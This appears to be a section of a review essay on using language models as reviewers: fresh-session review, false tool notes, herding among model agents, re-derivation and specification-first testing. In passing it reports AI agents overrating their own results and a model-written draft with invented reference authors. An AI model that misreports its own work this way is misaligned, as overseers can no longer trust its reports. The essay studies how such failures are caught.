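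It's also debatable how much of this is bias. Reviewers can reasonably read a reminder that false alarms cause delays as an instruction to object less often. A tool's verdict is normally evidence, but in the experiment the same label appeared on both vulnerable and harmless code, so following it couldn't help. With a reliable tool, the same deference could improve the review. The author's seniority is the least justified influence on a reviewer's verdict.

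Framing is harder to remove than an author's name, because every reviewer needs some instruction. Asking the models to look for violations of secure coding guidelines, rather than giving them a neutral request, raised recall by 16 points on average but also increased false alarms. Isolated and same-context reviewers should therefore get the same instruction when they are compared. Otherwise, the effect of different wording could be mistaken for a benefit of isolation.

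### Reports from automated tools

A label such as "SAFE" gives a reviewer nothing specific to check, whereas a tool's report on a particular line of code does. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, built a program that analyses C and C++ functions and writes notes about risky operations, for example whether the code checks an array index before using it. They then created two kinds of false note:

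- A false assurance, attached to a vulnerable function, states that the missing check exists and cites a line.
- A false alarm, attached to a repaired function, states that a check which does exist is missing or inadequate.

They compared each kind with true notes about the same operations, so only the truth of the notes changed.

The model deepseek-chat detected 75% of the vulnerable functions with true notes and 64% with false assurances. False alarms unexpectedly raised the share of repaired functions it correctly cleared, from 67% with true notes to 79%. Its answers suggest that the effects differed because it examined alarms more closely than assurances. It typically responded to an alarm by going to the cited operation, finding the check and rejecting the note, but it often repeated an assurance as fact without looking further. It disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the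 false assurances.

Liu and Gao then recorded a prediction and tested it on seven further models. Their measure of asymmetry compares how far each kind of false note moves verdicts towards its own claim:

```
A = [P(safe | false assurance)   − P(safe | true notes)]
  − [P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes)]
```

If false notes only made models more or less ready to object, the two brackets should be about equal and A close to zero. A averaged 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24). False notes therefore do more than change how readily a model objects, at least for claims it can check against the code, and a reassuring note can stop it from looking.

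The model's inability to refute false claims explains only part of the failure. When the researchers asked deepseek-chat to verify each claim in a separate call, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. But it's often harder to show that code lacks a check than to find one that exists, and the model refuted every false claim in fewer vulnerable functions than repaired ones.

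Withholding the assurances didn't improve detection when they were false, and it lowered recall by 10 points when the notes were true. Withholding the whole report might do less harm, since the full set of true notes had improved accuracy by only about two points over no notes, a difference that could be due to chance. Rewording the assurances as claims to verify at first produced a gain of 18 points, but on new functions the gain fell to 8 points and was no longer statistically significant.

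The most successful remedy moved the checking to a separate call. The model compared each claim with the code, and the auditing call then received the confirmed notes and a list of the refuted ones. On 300 new pairs of functions, this raised deepseek-chat's detection under false assurances from 54% to 66% and did no harm when the notes were true. A second model gained 6 points, which could be chance.

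Liu and Gao also tried staged disclosure, in which the model audits the code without the notes and then reconsiders with them. Only this arrangement made true notes measurably useful, with a gain of 5 points, but it did little against false assurances. They tested it only on the functions they used to develop their methods, so the evidence for it is weaker than for the separate check.

### Earlier verdicts

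Earlier verdicts can do harm even when nobody follows them blindly. Suppose eleven reviewers must decide whether the business-day function is correct. Both answers are equally likely beforehand, each reviewer's own reading of the code is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If they work separately and take a majority vote, they are right about 92% of the time:

```
Σ C(11, k) · 0.7ᵏ · 0.3¹¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.92      (k from 6 to 11)
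```

Now suppose the reviewers work in sequence, and each sees the earlier verdicts but not the reasons for them. They all know how reliable the others are, reason correctly, and follow their own reading when the evidence is evenly balanced. The first reviewer reports her own reading, and so does the second, because a conflicting verdict from the first would only balance his own evidence.

If the first two pass the function and the third thinks it has a bug, the odds that it is correct are (0.7/0.3)² × (0.3/0.7) = 7/3, a probability of 70%, so she should pass it. She would have passed it whatever she had found, so the fourth reviewer learns nothing from her verdict. He is in the same position as she was, so he and everyone after him will also pass it.

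The first two reviewers are both right in 49% of cases and both wrong in 9%. In the other 42% they disagree, their verdicts cancel out, and the third reviewer starts afresh. The chance that the eleventh verdict is right is therefore:

```
0.49 · (1 + 0.42 + 0.42² + 0.42³ + 0.42⁴) + 0.42⁵ · 0.7 ≈ 0.84
```

Adding more reviewers hardly helps, because the figure can't rise above 84.5%. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) described this mechanism in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. In their version, people toss a coin when their evidence is evenly balanced, which lowers the figure to about 75%. They also point out that such agreement is fragile because so little evidence supports it; in this example, a single test of the function on a Saturday could overturn eleven matching verdicts.

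The loss occurs because a verdict conveys little of what the reviewer found. If all eleven shared their own readings, the last reviewer could weigh them together and would also be right 92% of the time. The example therefore supports having reviewers record their findings before they see anyone else's, but it gives no reason to keep those findings separate afterwards.

Language models may follow one another more than people do. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), model agents made recommendations while they could see what others currently recommended. When this influence was weak, their choices departed from independent judgment about nine times as far as people's did in an earlier music-download experiment, and when it was strong, about four times as far. The tasks differed, so the comparison is only rough. Models without a reasoning mode departed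 two to three times as far as reasoning models. The agents weren't looking for errors, so a panel of reviewers might herd more or less than this.

Models also give more weight to earlier answers attributed to human experts than to those attributed to other models, according to *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026). The experiment varied the source's authority separately from its accuracy, so a wrong verdict under an expert's name may be particularly hard for later reviewers to correct.

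The 92% figure assumes independent errors, so it is too optimistic for a panel of language models, which share many errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the errors of nine model judges overlapped so much that the panel was worth only about two independent judges. Reviewers can therefore still make the same mistakes when earlier verdicts are hidden and they can't copy one another.

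### Long inputs

The length of a transcript alone can also make a review worse. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, gave five models mathematics, question-answering and coding tasks with extra text in the input. Performance fell by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew, even when the models could retrieve all the relevant information. It still fell when the researchers replaced the extra text with blank space, so distracting content can't be the whole explanation.

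These models are no longer current, and a real transcript contains relevant material as well as padding, so the figures don't predict how much worse a current reviewer would do after reading a full session. They do complicate any comparison between a reviewer with the transcript and one without it. If the reviewer with the transcript finds fewer errors, the transcript may have misled it or been too long. Giving a third reviewer the artifact and the same amount of irrelevant text could help separate the two explanations. If the third reviewer did as badly as the one with the transcript, length would be the more likely cause.

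## Reviewing a finished artifact in a fresh session

The simplest way to stop a transcript from swaying a reviewer is to leave it out. Song calls this Cross-Context Review and describes four steps:

1. The user and a model produce the artifact in one session, with whatever instructions, drafts and corrections that takes.
2. The user copies out the finished artifact and leaves the conversation behind.
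3. A new session gets the artifact and a standard prompt. The prompt asks about factual accuracy, internal consistency, fitness for the intended environment, possible misreadings and missing content. For each problem, the reviewer gives a location, description, type, severity and suggested fix.
4. The user takes the findings back to the original session, or to another new one, and corrects the artifact.

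Song tested this on 30 artifacts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors, one of each of five types. One tutorial signs two kinds of login token with the same key, and one script credits OpenAI with a protocol that Anthropic created. Opus 4.6 also did the reviewing, under four conditions, with three runs through all 30 artifacts in each. These are the results after Song's later corrections:

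| Reviewer | What it saw besides the artifact | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | Nothing | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | The conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session with the request | The original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | The conversation and its first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

(Song calculates F1 for each review and then averages, so the average F1 differs slightly from the harmonic mean of the two columns beside it.) The fresh session scored only 1.5 points higher than a single same-session review. It found slightly fewer of the planted errors, but scored higher because fewer of its reports were false alarms.

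### How the main result shrank

In the first version of the paper, from March 2026, the single same-session review had an F1 of 24.6%, 4.0 points below the fresh session. Song concluded that a fresh session beat all three alternatives and that separating the contexts was the reason.

He later audited the session records. In the third run of the single same-session review, 92% of the error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. He couldn't confirm that a model had produced them, so he excluded the run, which raised that condition's F1 to 27.1%.

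The audit also showed how much the result varied between runs. Song gives the F1 scores for each run in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, his later study of reviewers from several developers:

| Reviewer | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | 37.2% | 25.0% | 23.7% |
| Same session, one review | 25.7% | 28.6% | excluded (19.4%) |
| Fresh session with the request | 23.8% | 20.8% | 26.9% |
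| Same session, second review | 18.7% | 22.5% | 23.9% |

The fresh session came first only in run 1, although the first version reported the same ranking in all three runs. In run 2 the single same-session review beat it, and in run 3 it came last of the three remaining conditions. The original significance tests used only run 1.

The revised tests average the available runs and correct for multiple comparisons. The fresh session still beats the second same-session review (adjusted p = 0.004), but the evidence doesn't establish that it beats the single same-session review (p = 0.26) or the fresh session with the request (p = 0.057). Excluding the doubtful run affects the comparison with the single same-session review, which has an uncorrected p of 0.021 when that run is included. Dropping the run was reasonable, since a result that depends on it is hard to trust. The other same-model records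 also lack the models' raw output, and Song describes them as unverified rather than clean.

The one significant result is open to question. For the second same-session review, the experiment's script prompts the model to focus on parts it didn't mention before. That steers it away from errors it has already found, so if the score counts only the second list, the prompt accounts for some of the same-session review's disadvantage. Song now concludes, more narrowly, that a user who wants a second review is better off running it in a fresh session.

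The case for hiding the original request is also weak. In the fresh session with the request, Song also told the reviewer that an AI had written the text, so the request wasn't the only difference between the two fresh conditions. When he gave the artifacts to other models, withholding the request raised F1 by 3.0 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but lowered it by 0.2 for GPT-5.4. He didn't test whether these differences could be due to chance.

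### Language, scoring and planted errors

The reviewers also wrote in different languages. According to the revised paper, both same-session reviewers wrote in Korean and both kinds of fresh session wrote in English. Song argues that language can't be the whole explanation, because the fresh session with the request also used English and did worse. But according to Song's later study, 20 of the 30 artifact-only reviews in run 1 were in English, while the other conditions' reviews were mostly in Korean. If so, that argument fails for the only run where the fresh session clearly led.

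The effect of language could go either way. The model may reason better in English, but the program that scored the reviews compares them with Korean descriptions of the errors. It awards points as follows:

```
same line number as the planted error        +3  (or +1 if within five lines)
share of the error's keywords in the report  × 4
same error type                              +1
counts as a match                            if the total is at least 2
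```

A report on the right line gets three points and counts as a hit, even if it only complains about a variable name. But a reviewer who explains the Saturday bug in English and names the function instead of the line could get only the point for error type, and the program would record a false alarm. It also records one whenever a reviewer finds a real mistake that nobody planted. Song didn't check the matches by hand, so the true precision could be higher or lower than reported.

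A deeper problem is that, according to Song's logs, Opus 4.6 inserted these errors in separate sessions after it had written the artifacts. The production conversation therefore contained no argument for them, and may even have contained the correct original text. When a generator makes a mistake while writing, its reasons are often in the conversation. The experiment left out much of what might mislead a same-session reviewer, so it may understate the benefit of a fresh session.

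The comparison may also understate what a reviewer loses without the author's context. The artifacts came from fixed prompts, so the authoring sessions were unlikely to include a remark like the client's rule on Saturdays. Opus 4.6 wrote and reviewed everything, so the comparison can't show whether other models would behave the same way.

### Which errors the reviewers found

The fresh-session review found 48% of the factual errors and 37% of the internal contradictions, but only 19% of the passages a reader could misunderstand and 19% of the important omissions. It did worst on contextual errors, which would cause problems where the artifact was used, finding 13% of them compared with 18% for the single same-session review.

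A reviewer who remembers the conversation might well have an advantage in finding contextual errors. The second same-session review also found more of them (16%) than the fresh session did. But the counts are small, since 13% is about 12 detections in 90 reviews and 18% is about 11 in 60. Knowing the request didn't help either, as the fresh session with the request found only 9%. In the later study, GPT-5.4 found 31% from the artifact alone, so a capable reviewer can find many of these errors without the conversation.

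The first version also reported that the fresh session's advantage was largest for critical errors, of which it found 40% and the single same-session review found 29%. That comparison includes the run that Song later excluded.

### Adding a second round

Human reviewers often ask the author questions and then look again. *More Rounds, More Noise* (Song, 2026) tested whether this helps a model by comparing one fresh review of the same 30 artifacts with three kinds of second round. The second reviewer saw either the questions from the first round, those questions with the author's answers, or only the artifact, without knowing that anyone had reviewed it before. The "author" was also a new session with only the artifact and the questions, so its answers added nothing from the production context.

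The two-round scores combine the reports from both rounds. False alarms and repeats are averages per artifact, where a repeat is a second report of the same planted error.

| Reviews | False alarms | Repeats | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 5.23 | 1.43 | 29.7% | 52.9% | 37.6% |
| Second round with questions | 9.17 | 3.27 | 19.7% | 59.1% | 29.3% |
| Second round with questions and answers | 8.47 | 3.70 | 20.4% | 60.7% | 30.3% |
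| Second round with the artifact only | 9.70 | 5.60 | 16.8% | 62.0% | 26.3% |

Every kind of second round raised recall and lowered F1. The second round with questions and answers found 0.37 new errors per artifact and added 3.24 false alarms, about nine for each new error, compared with two for each error found in the first round.

The F1 of 37.6% for a single fresh review is well above the 28.6% in the original experiment. Song attributes the difference to an improved scoring program, which handles Korean word endings and near matches, and says that it gives comparable values on the original reviews. The scoring program can't be the whole explanation, because the reviewers also reported about twice as many problems per artifact (9.3 instead of 4.5), which scoring doesn't affect. The follow-up ran the model through a different interface with a Korean prompt, and nearly all its reviews were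 in Korean. The two F1 scores therefore aren't comparable, although comparisons within the follow-up are fair.

Song attributes the extra false alarms to "false positive pressure". He argues that the first round finds the easy errors, and a reviewer that must then produce more starts to invent them. This may happen, but his results don't show it. The first review missed nearly half of the planted errors, so many remained. More importantly, the second reviewer that was given only the artifact wasn't told about the first round, so it couldn't have been under pressure to add to an earlier list. It still added 4.47 false alarms per artifact, more than either of the reviewers that were told.

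A simpler explanation is that each review contains many false alarms, and pooling two reviews adds them together. If so, how a developer combines the reviews matters more than how many there are. When Song took three independent fresh reviews and kept only the findings that at least two shared, F1 was 39.3%. That is less than two points better than a single review, for three times the work, but far better than the 26.3% from pooling two. A developer who would rather check extra false alarms than miss an error might still prefer to pool the reviews.

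The results also don't show that reviewers do better with less information. Song points out that, of the three second reviewers, the one with the most information had the highest F1 and the one with the least had the lowest. Part of that gap arises because he counts repeats against precision, and a reviewer that can't see the first list can't avoid repeating it. If repeats are excluded, the F1 calculated from the averages is about 37% for the second round with questions and answers, about 35% for each of the other two, and about 41% for a single review.

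Extra information did cause one problem. In a pilot, the prompt also asked the second reviewer to check the author's answers, and in one case three of its four new findings criticised the answers instead of the artifact. Telling the reviewer to use the answers only for reference slightly reduced false alarms, from 11.4 to 10.5 per artifact.

### A test for memorised solutions

Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Verification*, applied session isolation to a different problem, contamination, in which a model does well on a benchmark because it saw the solutions in training. Song had Opus 4.6 solve nine SWE-bench problems five times each, always in a fresh session. He reasoned that a memorised solution would come out the same every time, while one the model had worked out would vary.

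On two problems, all five solutions were identical and matched the official one exactly or almost exactly. The model also began writing code without analysing the problem first. This is good evidence that it had memorised the solutions. Song's claim of "perfect separation" between contaminated and uncontaminated problems has much weaker support, because he classified the problems partly by the score he was testing. One of the three problems suspected of contamination beforehand scored only 0.51, so he reclassified it as genuine reasoning. Another, chosen for its faulty tests, scored 0.64, and he reclassified it as contaminated. Under the original labels the groups overlap, since a control problem scored 0.53.

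Song goes further and calls information restriction "the necessary condition" for effective review by language models. The contamination test can't support this because it doesn't compare fresh sessions with a shared one. He also cites the first version's 4.0-point gain for fresh-session review, but that gain has since shrunk to 1.5 points and is no longer significant.

His remaining evidence includes the pilot in which later AI reviewers only confirmed earlier conclusions. It covered three artifacts, and Opus 4.6 played every role. As "verifier" it confirmed all 15 findings from the first review, and as "director" it then accepted all 15, although the scoring program had credited only about a third. No reviewer in the pilot judged the findings without the explanations attached to them, so the pilot can't show that hiding those explanations would have helped.

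### Other models and real mistakes

Song's later study doesn't repeat the main comparison with another model. GPT-5.4 and the Gemini models reviewed the artifacts but hadn't written them, so they had no production session to review them in. His news fact-checking test used 43 errors that PolitiFact had identified, but it also lacked a same-session reviewer. He then reanalysed ReaLMistake, a collection of mistakes that models had actually made, to see whether a second model helps, but this doesn't test the effect of context either.

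Song's first paper includes an informal example with real mistakes. A fresh session reviewed the draft and found 15 errors, including two contradictions between the abstract and the results. Another fresh session then checked the references and found wrong or invented author names in seven of the 15 entries. Nobody asked the session that wrote the draft to review it, so the example can't show that a fresh session was necessary. A reviewer with only the draft also couldn't have found the paper's most serious problem, because the evidence for it was in the session records.

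The best evidence on other models is therefore still Khullar and colleagues' work on self-attribution bias. It supports using a fresh session but does not support hiding information from it.

### Separate reviewers in coding tools

InfoQ (2026) reports that agents in Anthropic's work on long coding tasks often overrated their own results, especially in subjective areas such as design. The company added a separate evaluator agent, and Prithvi Rajasekaran, an engineering lead there, calls the separation "a strong lever".

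The evaluator also had four grading criteria and a few worked examples, and it used the finished web pages in a browser. Anthropic says that reliable grading depended on first developing criteria for subjective judgments. A team that makes all these changes together can't tell how much the separation contributed.

Anthropic's evaluator also works in repeated rounds, but its generator revises the work after each critique, so the evaluator has something new to judge. This is consistent with Song's advice to review once, because Song's second reviewers looked at an unchanged artifact.

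Anthropic's guide to its coding tool Claude Code gives a different reason to start new sessions: the model's performance declines as its context fills up. Course slides from UT Austin recommend saving the changed lines of code to a file and having a fresh session review it, instead of asking the session that wrote the code whether it missed anything. The slides add that a new context is "not automatically smarter". Song cites an OpenAI plugin that lets Claude Code users have OpenAI's Codex review their work, which changes the model as well as the session.

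A fresh session may not fully isolate the reviewer, because coding agents can read files. The verifier in *OpenSkill* runs in the same container as the creator, and only the separate session and the verifier's prompt keep it away from the creator's code. Song ran GPT-5.4 through a tool that could read its working directory, and has no record of which directory that was. None of the model's findings mention the answer key, but he can't rule out that the model had access to it. A developer can hide the generator's notes and drafts by starting the reviewer in a directory that doesn't contain them and blocking its access to the rest of the file system.

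## Deriving the answer again without seeing the first attempt

A reviewer in a fresh session still reads the generator's answer, which can influence the review even without an explanation. In re-derivation, the reviewer works out its own answer from the task and the source material before seeing the generator's.

Suppose a reviewer has to find the date ten business days after Monday 2 November 2026. She counts on a calendar and gets Monday 16 November, but the faulty business-day function counts Saturday 7 November and returns Friday 13 November. The mismatch reveals a problem even if she would have overlooked the `>= 6` in the code, but it doesn't show which date is right. To settle that, she has to look at the code and perhaps ask what the client meant by a business day.

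### Checking a draft without looking at it

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) introduced an early version of this method for language models in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*. The model drafts an answer, writes questions to check its facts, answers them, and revises the draft. In one example, ChatGPT listed Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York, but when asked separately where she was born, it answered Chicago.

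The variants differ in what the model sees while it answers the check questions. In the "joint" version, the draft is still in its input. The "two-step" version answers all the questions in a new prompt without the draft, and the "factored" version gives each question a prompt of its own. A last version adds a separate step that compares each new answer with the draft. These are the results for Llama 65B, an open model from Meta, which had no access to documents or search:

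| Method | Lists of people by birthplace: correct names | Lists from Wikipedia categories: correct entries | Biographies: supported facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 17% | 12% | 55.9% |
| Joint | 29% | 15% | 60.8% |
| Two-step | 36% | 21% | not tested |
| Factored | 32% | 22% | 63.7% |
| Factored, with explicit comparison | not tested | not tested | 71.4% |

Hiding the draft helped on all three tasks but accounted for only part of the gain. On the birthplace lists, checking with the draft in view added 12 points, and hiding the draft added another 3 to 7. On the biographies, hiding the draft added 2.9 points, and explicitly comparing the answers with the draft added 7.7. A model can answer a check question correctly and still fail to notice that the answer contradicts the draft.

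Some of the gain also comes from asking smaller questions. Only about 17% of the names in the draft birthplace lists were right, yet the model correctly answered about 70% of the questions about individual names. These figures measure different things, since a correct answer can show that a name doesn't belong on the list, as it does for Clinton. But they suggest that the model had learned many facts that it failed to use when writing a list. A reviewer who can see the draft could also benefit from smaller questions.

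The wording of a question can reveal the draft's claim to the reviewer. "Was Hillary Clinton born in New York?" contains the claim being tested, and in the researchers' examples ChatGPT tended to agree with such claims whether or not they were true. On the category lists, factored checking reached 22% with open questions and 19% with yes/no questions.

The method depends on what the model knows. Without outside data, the model may confirm a wrong answer, as *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out. *MARCH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives the checker documents to work from and uses its answers to train the generator. One model plays three roles: the Solver answers a query from the documents, the Proposer splits that response into questions and answers, and the Checker answers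 the same questions from the documents without seeing the response. If any of the Checker's answers doesn't match the Proposer's, the whole response is penalized.

After this training, the share of Llama-3.1-8B's responses that were consistent with their sources rose from 55% to 75% on average across two benchmarks. An isolated checker can evidently supply a useful training signal. It is less clear whether the isolation is necessary, because the main experiments vary the reward and which roles are trained, but don't include a Checker that sees the response.

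### Reproducing a whole analysis

A birthplace is easy to look up again, but much professional work ends in a judgment that rests on many figures and definitions. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *VADE*, apply re-derivation to work of this kind. Their system uses public documents, such as company filings and court records, to build test questions for AI agents, and every question needs a reliable reference answer. Separate AI workers, most of them running on GPT-5.6 Sol, handle the steps. One writes a reference analysis from quoted evidence. Another, the reproducer, then receives three things:

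- the objective of the analysis;
- the quoted passages on which the analysis rests;
- a neutral description of each required output, with its type and unit, under a label such as "output-001".

The reproducer doesn't see the reference analysis, its calculations, the scoring rules or the wording of the question. For each output, it has to show its calculation and name the passages it used. If the evidence doesn't settle an output, the reproducer must report a gap instead of guessing.

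A third worker compares the two analyses. For each output, it records an exact match, a match within a preset tolerance, a difference, or a failure to reproduce, and it traces every difference that matters to its cause. The system repairs the reference analysis if the error is there, or has a new reproducer start again if the first one made the mistake. The third worker also checks the evidence again when the two analyses agree, because both may have used the same wrong company, period or version of a document.

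In one example, the question was whether the profit margin of Public Storage, an American storage company, moved differently in the second quarter of 2026 than over the first half of the year. According to the reference analysis, the margin fell by 1.2 percentage points in the quarter and 0.5 over the half-year, a gap of 0.7. The first reproducer found the same gap but left out how much of it came from direct and indirect costs. The next one produced all nine outputs. The reference analysis was correct, so the mismatch was a false alarm that led to an extra run.

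Across the whole production run, comparison with the reproduction exposed defects in 5.9% of the finance candidates and 16.2% of the law candidates.

### What readers of the same analysis missed

Chen and colleagues also tested whether a reviewer who simply read the reference analysis would have found those defects. For 133 of the defects, 56 in finance and 77 in law, they gave an inspector the unrepaired analysis and the evidence. A second inspector then read the first one's report and looked again. Both inspectors used GPT-5.6 Sol and had the same budget as the reproducer.

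The inspectors correctly identified 76 of the defects (57%). In another 15 cases (11%) they raised a concern about the right item but described the wrong problem, and they missed the remaining 42 (32%). Many of the missed defects were serious, since fixing 29 of the 42 had required changing the main conclusion.

The largest group of misses involved analyses that were internally consistent, although the same evidence supported another reasonable answer that the scoring rules would have rejected. The inspectors missed 16 of 28 such defects. They also missed 7 of 12 conclusions that went further than the evidence, but they caught most cases of missing evidence, numerical errors and mistakes of scope. A reader who checks whether each step follows from the last has no reason to object to a consistent analysis, while someone who starts from the evidence may reach a different answer.

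However, the test can't show that reproduction finds more defects than reading does, because reproduction had already found all 133 defects used in the test. Suppose the original analyses contained 200 defects, and the inspectors would have found 60 of the 67 that reproduction missed. They would then have found 136 in total, three more than reproduction. The second inspector may also have added little, having read the first one's report.

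A smaller check avoids part of this problem. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol write 50 finance tasks and reference answers without the system's safeguards, then checked all 50 both by reviewing them against the sources and by independently reproducing the answers. The review found 12 of the 16 defective answers, and only reproduction found the other 4. The published figures don't show how many of the 12 reproduction also found, so reproduction could have found fewer than the review overall.

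The review followed the system's "consistency review", in which the reviewer reads the work and also recalculates the important numbers with the reference answer in view. The four extra defects are therefore some evidence that hiding the answer helps, beyond the benefit of redoing the work. But four is a small number, and a second review might have found some of them too.

The two methods also detect different problems. In normal production, the consistency review comes after reproduction, and it still sent back 47% of the finance tasks and 38% of the law tasks at first review. The most common reason for repairs was a mismatch between the question and its scoring rules, such as a required item that the question didn't ask for. The reproducer sees neither the question nor the rules, so it can't find such a mismatch.

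### Tests written from the specification

In software, a reviewer can do something similar by writing tests from the specification before looking at the code. Each test defines what the program should do in a particular case. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) compared tests written after seeing the code with tests written without seeing it.

Their generator, which they call the builder, was Claude Sonnet 5.5. It built three small services, one for documents and payments, one for room bookings, and one for equipment loans. For each, it received a specification with ten requirements and a few visible tests, wrote a program and its own tests, and revised them for up to five rounds. Models from Mistral and Alibaba wrote the specifications and faults for the booking and loan services, so the researchers couldn't tailor those to their hypothesis.

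A verifier, also Claude Sonnet 5.5 but in a fresh session, then wrote more tests in one or both of two phases:

- Phase A: the verifier sees the specification and the name of the component to test, but not the code. Its tests are final before phase B begins.
- Phase B: the verifier also reads the program. It then receives up to six "mutants", versions of the program with a small deliberate change that its tests failed to notice, and may add tests to catch them.

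To measure detection, Sion and April ran each set of tests against 46 faulty versions of correct reference programs. Each fault was a small edit that the visible tests didn't catch. They repeated everything five times per service. The last two columns give the share of tests that wrongly reject correct behaviour and the number of tokens used beyond the builder's original work.

| Who wrote the tests | Worked from | Faults detected | Wrong tests | Extra tokens |
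|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | Specification, visible tests and its own code | 85.1% | 0.6% | none |
| Verifier, phase A only | Specification | 90.6% | 1.9% | 67,400 |
| Verifier, phase B only | Specification and code | 93.7% | 1.0% | 76,400 |
| Verifier, both phases | Specification, then code | 95.4% | 0.7% | 125,900 |
| GPT-5.5 as verifier, both phases | Specification, then code | 85.1% | 2.3% | 69,800 |

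Before the main runs, Sion and April registered the hypothesis that the two-phase verifier would detect more faults than the builder's own tests. It did, with a higher detection rate on 11 faults, a lower rate on 1, and a tie on 34 (corrected p = 0.006). The advantage came from two of the services. On the equipment loans, the builder's tests and all three versions of the Claude verifier caught the same 14 of 15 faults in every run.

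The two-phase verifier's advantage came from faults in behaviour that the builder had programmed correctly but not tested. For example, a payment service uses an "idempotency key" to recognise a repeated request and avoid charging twice. The specification tied the key to the user, so it should still prevent a double charge after a new login. The builder's program did this, but its tests never checked it. One planted fault tied the key to the login session instead, and another did the same to a similar marker used for paging through results. In ten opportunities to catch these faults, the builder's tests caught none and the verifier caught six.

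### Isolation or extra effort?

Sion and April conclude that independence of context made the evidence stronger. But besides a fresh context, the verifier had a separate assignment to write tests, a large additional budget and, in phase B, mutants that pointed to gaps in its work. The builder wrote its tests while also writing the program, and nobody asked it for more.

A fairer comparison would ask the builder, in its original session, to write more tests with the same number of tokens and the same help from mutants as the verifier had. If the builder then caught the login-session faults, extra effort would explain much of the gain. The mutants can't explain all of it, because the phase A verifier beat the builder's tests without them. But that verifier also had a second attempt, which the builder didn't get.

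The results also give little support for hiding the code. The verifier that could read the program from the start detected slightly more faults than the one that worked from the specification alone. Sion and April say that phase A "carries most of the detection" because, in the two-phase condition, only phase A caught the fault 27 times, only phase B 7 times, and both 186 times. The order of the phases partly explains this split, since phase B came second and could already see the phase A tests. Phase B's own tests caught 84% of the faults, compared with about 94% when the same kind of verifier worked alone.

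More importantly, the study can't measure the main danger of showing code to someone who writes tests, which is that they will treat its mistakes as intended behaviour. A tester who reads `>= 6` in the business-day function might write a test that expects Saturday to count as a business day, which a tester with only the client's request would be less likely to do. But the builder's code was correct in all 15 runs, and the faults were in versions that the verifiers never saw.

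Hiding the code did seem to help verifiers notice gaps in the specification. Sion and April deliberately left five points open in the documents service. When Claude started from the specification, it raised two of them, each in at least three of five runs. One was whether an empty idempotency key is valid. The builder never raised either point, and neither did the verifier that started with the code. Working code already answers such questions, which may be why a tester who reads it doesn't think to ask them. GPT-5.5 raised neither point when it started from the specification, so the benefit also depends on the model.

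### The verifier from another provider

GPT-5.5 detected fewer faults than the Claude verifier under the same two-phase procedure. Claude did better on thirteen faults and GPT-5.5 on none (corrected p = 0.0005). This doesn't show that model independence has no value, because GPT-5.5 may be worse at writing tests for these services, and its condition used little more than half as many tokens. Sion and April acknowledge that comparing a single pair of models can't distinguish a difference between providers from a difference in ability.

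To separate the effect of changing models from differences in overall ability, each model would have to build programs and test both its own and the other's. If changing models helps, each should catch more faults in the other's programs than its overall ability would predict. The detection rates also measure each set of tests separately, but a developer who already has the builder's tests needs to know how many additional faults a second model would catch. A weaker tester could still be useful if it missed different faults.

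### Tests that reject correct programs

An independent tester can misread the specification and reject a correct program. The researchers first counted 323 of the verifiers' tests as invalid, but 282 of these failed because the study's test runner called them without the inputs they needed. In one run, the builder correctly identified the cause and left its code alone. After the researchers corrected this error, 0.7% to 2.3% of the verifiers' tests were wrong. Most of those required behavior that the specification left open, such as accepting passwords with characters that the program can't encode.

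Even a small error rate matters if one failed test is enough to block a release. With 100 tests, each independently wrong 0.7% of the time, the chance of at least one wrong test is about 50%:

```
1 − 0.993¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.50
```

In the corrected results, such a rule would have blocked a correct program in 8 of 15 runs with the two-phase Claude verifier, and in none with the builder's own tests. The study can't show how many faulty programs the rule would stop, because the builder produced none. No wrong test led the builder to break a correct program, so the drawback in this case was the time someone would need to examine the disputed tests.

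### When re-derivation fails

If a task has several valid answers, two correct derivations can disagree. In the Public Storage example, the company's rounded margins give a gap of 0.7 points and its dollar amounts give 0.76. The scoring rules have to accept both, or a correct answer will be marked wrong.

The reproducer can also agree with the reference answer when another answer is valid. In a banking task that Chen and colleagues describe, the reproducer confirmed the reference answer, but the question also allowed a source that supported a different figure. The reproducer couldn't have found that source, because it had only the passages selected for the first answer. Finance experts later examined 186 finished tasks that had passed reproduction and found substantive problems in 12, nine of which concerned the fairness of the scoring. Giving the reproducer the complete sources would make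 such problems easier to find, but the reproducer would then have to repeat the search as well as the analysis.

An ambiguous request causes similar trouble. If the client's Saturday rule applies, 13 November was the correct date, and a reviewer who doesn't know the rule will raise a false alarm. A developer can reduce this risk by giving the reviewer the client's messages and hiding only what the generator wrote.

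Compute is another limit. A typical *VADE* task took 24.4 million tokens to build, of which 34% went on constructing the reference analysis, reproducing it, and reviewing and repairing the task. Repeating a large piece of work in full may take as much compute as doing it the first time. *Solver Agent* reduces this by calling a verifier during the work only for steps that the main solver classifies as pivotal. Another verifier then checks the complete solution before the answer is released. Letting the solver choose the steps is a weakness, since it may not classify the one with the error as pivotal.

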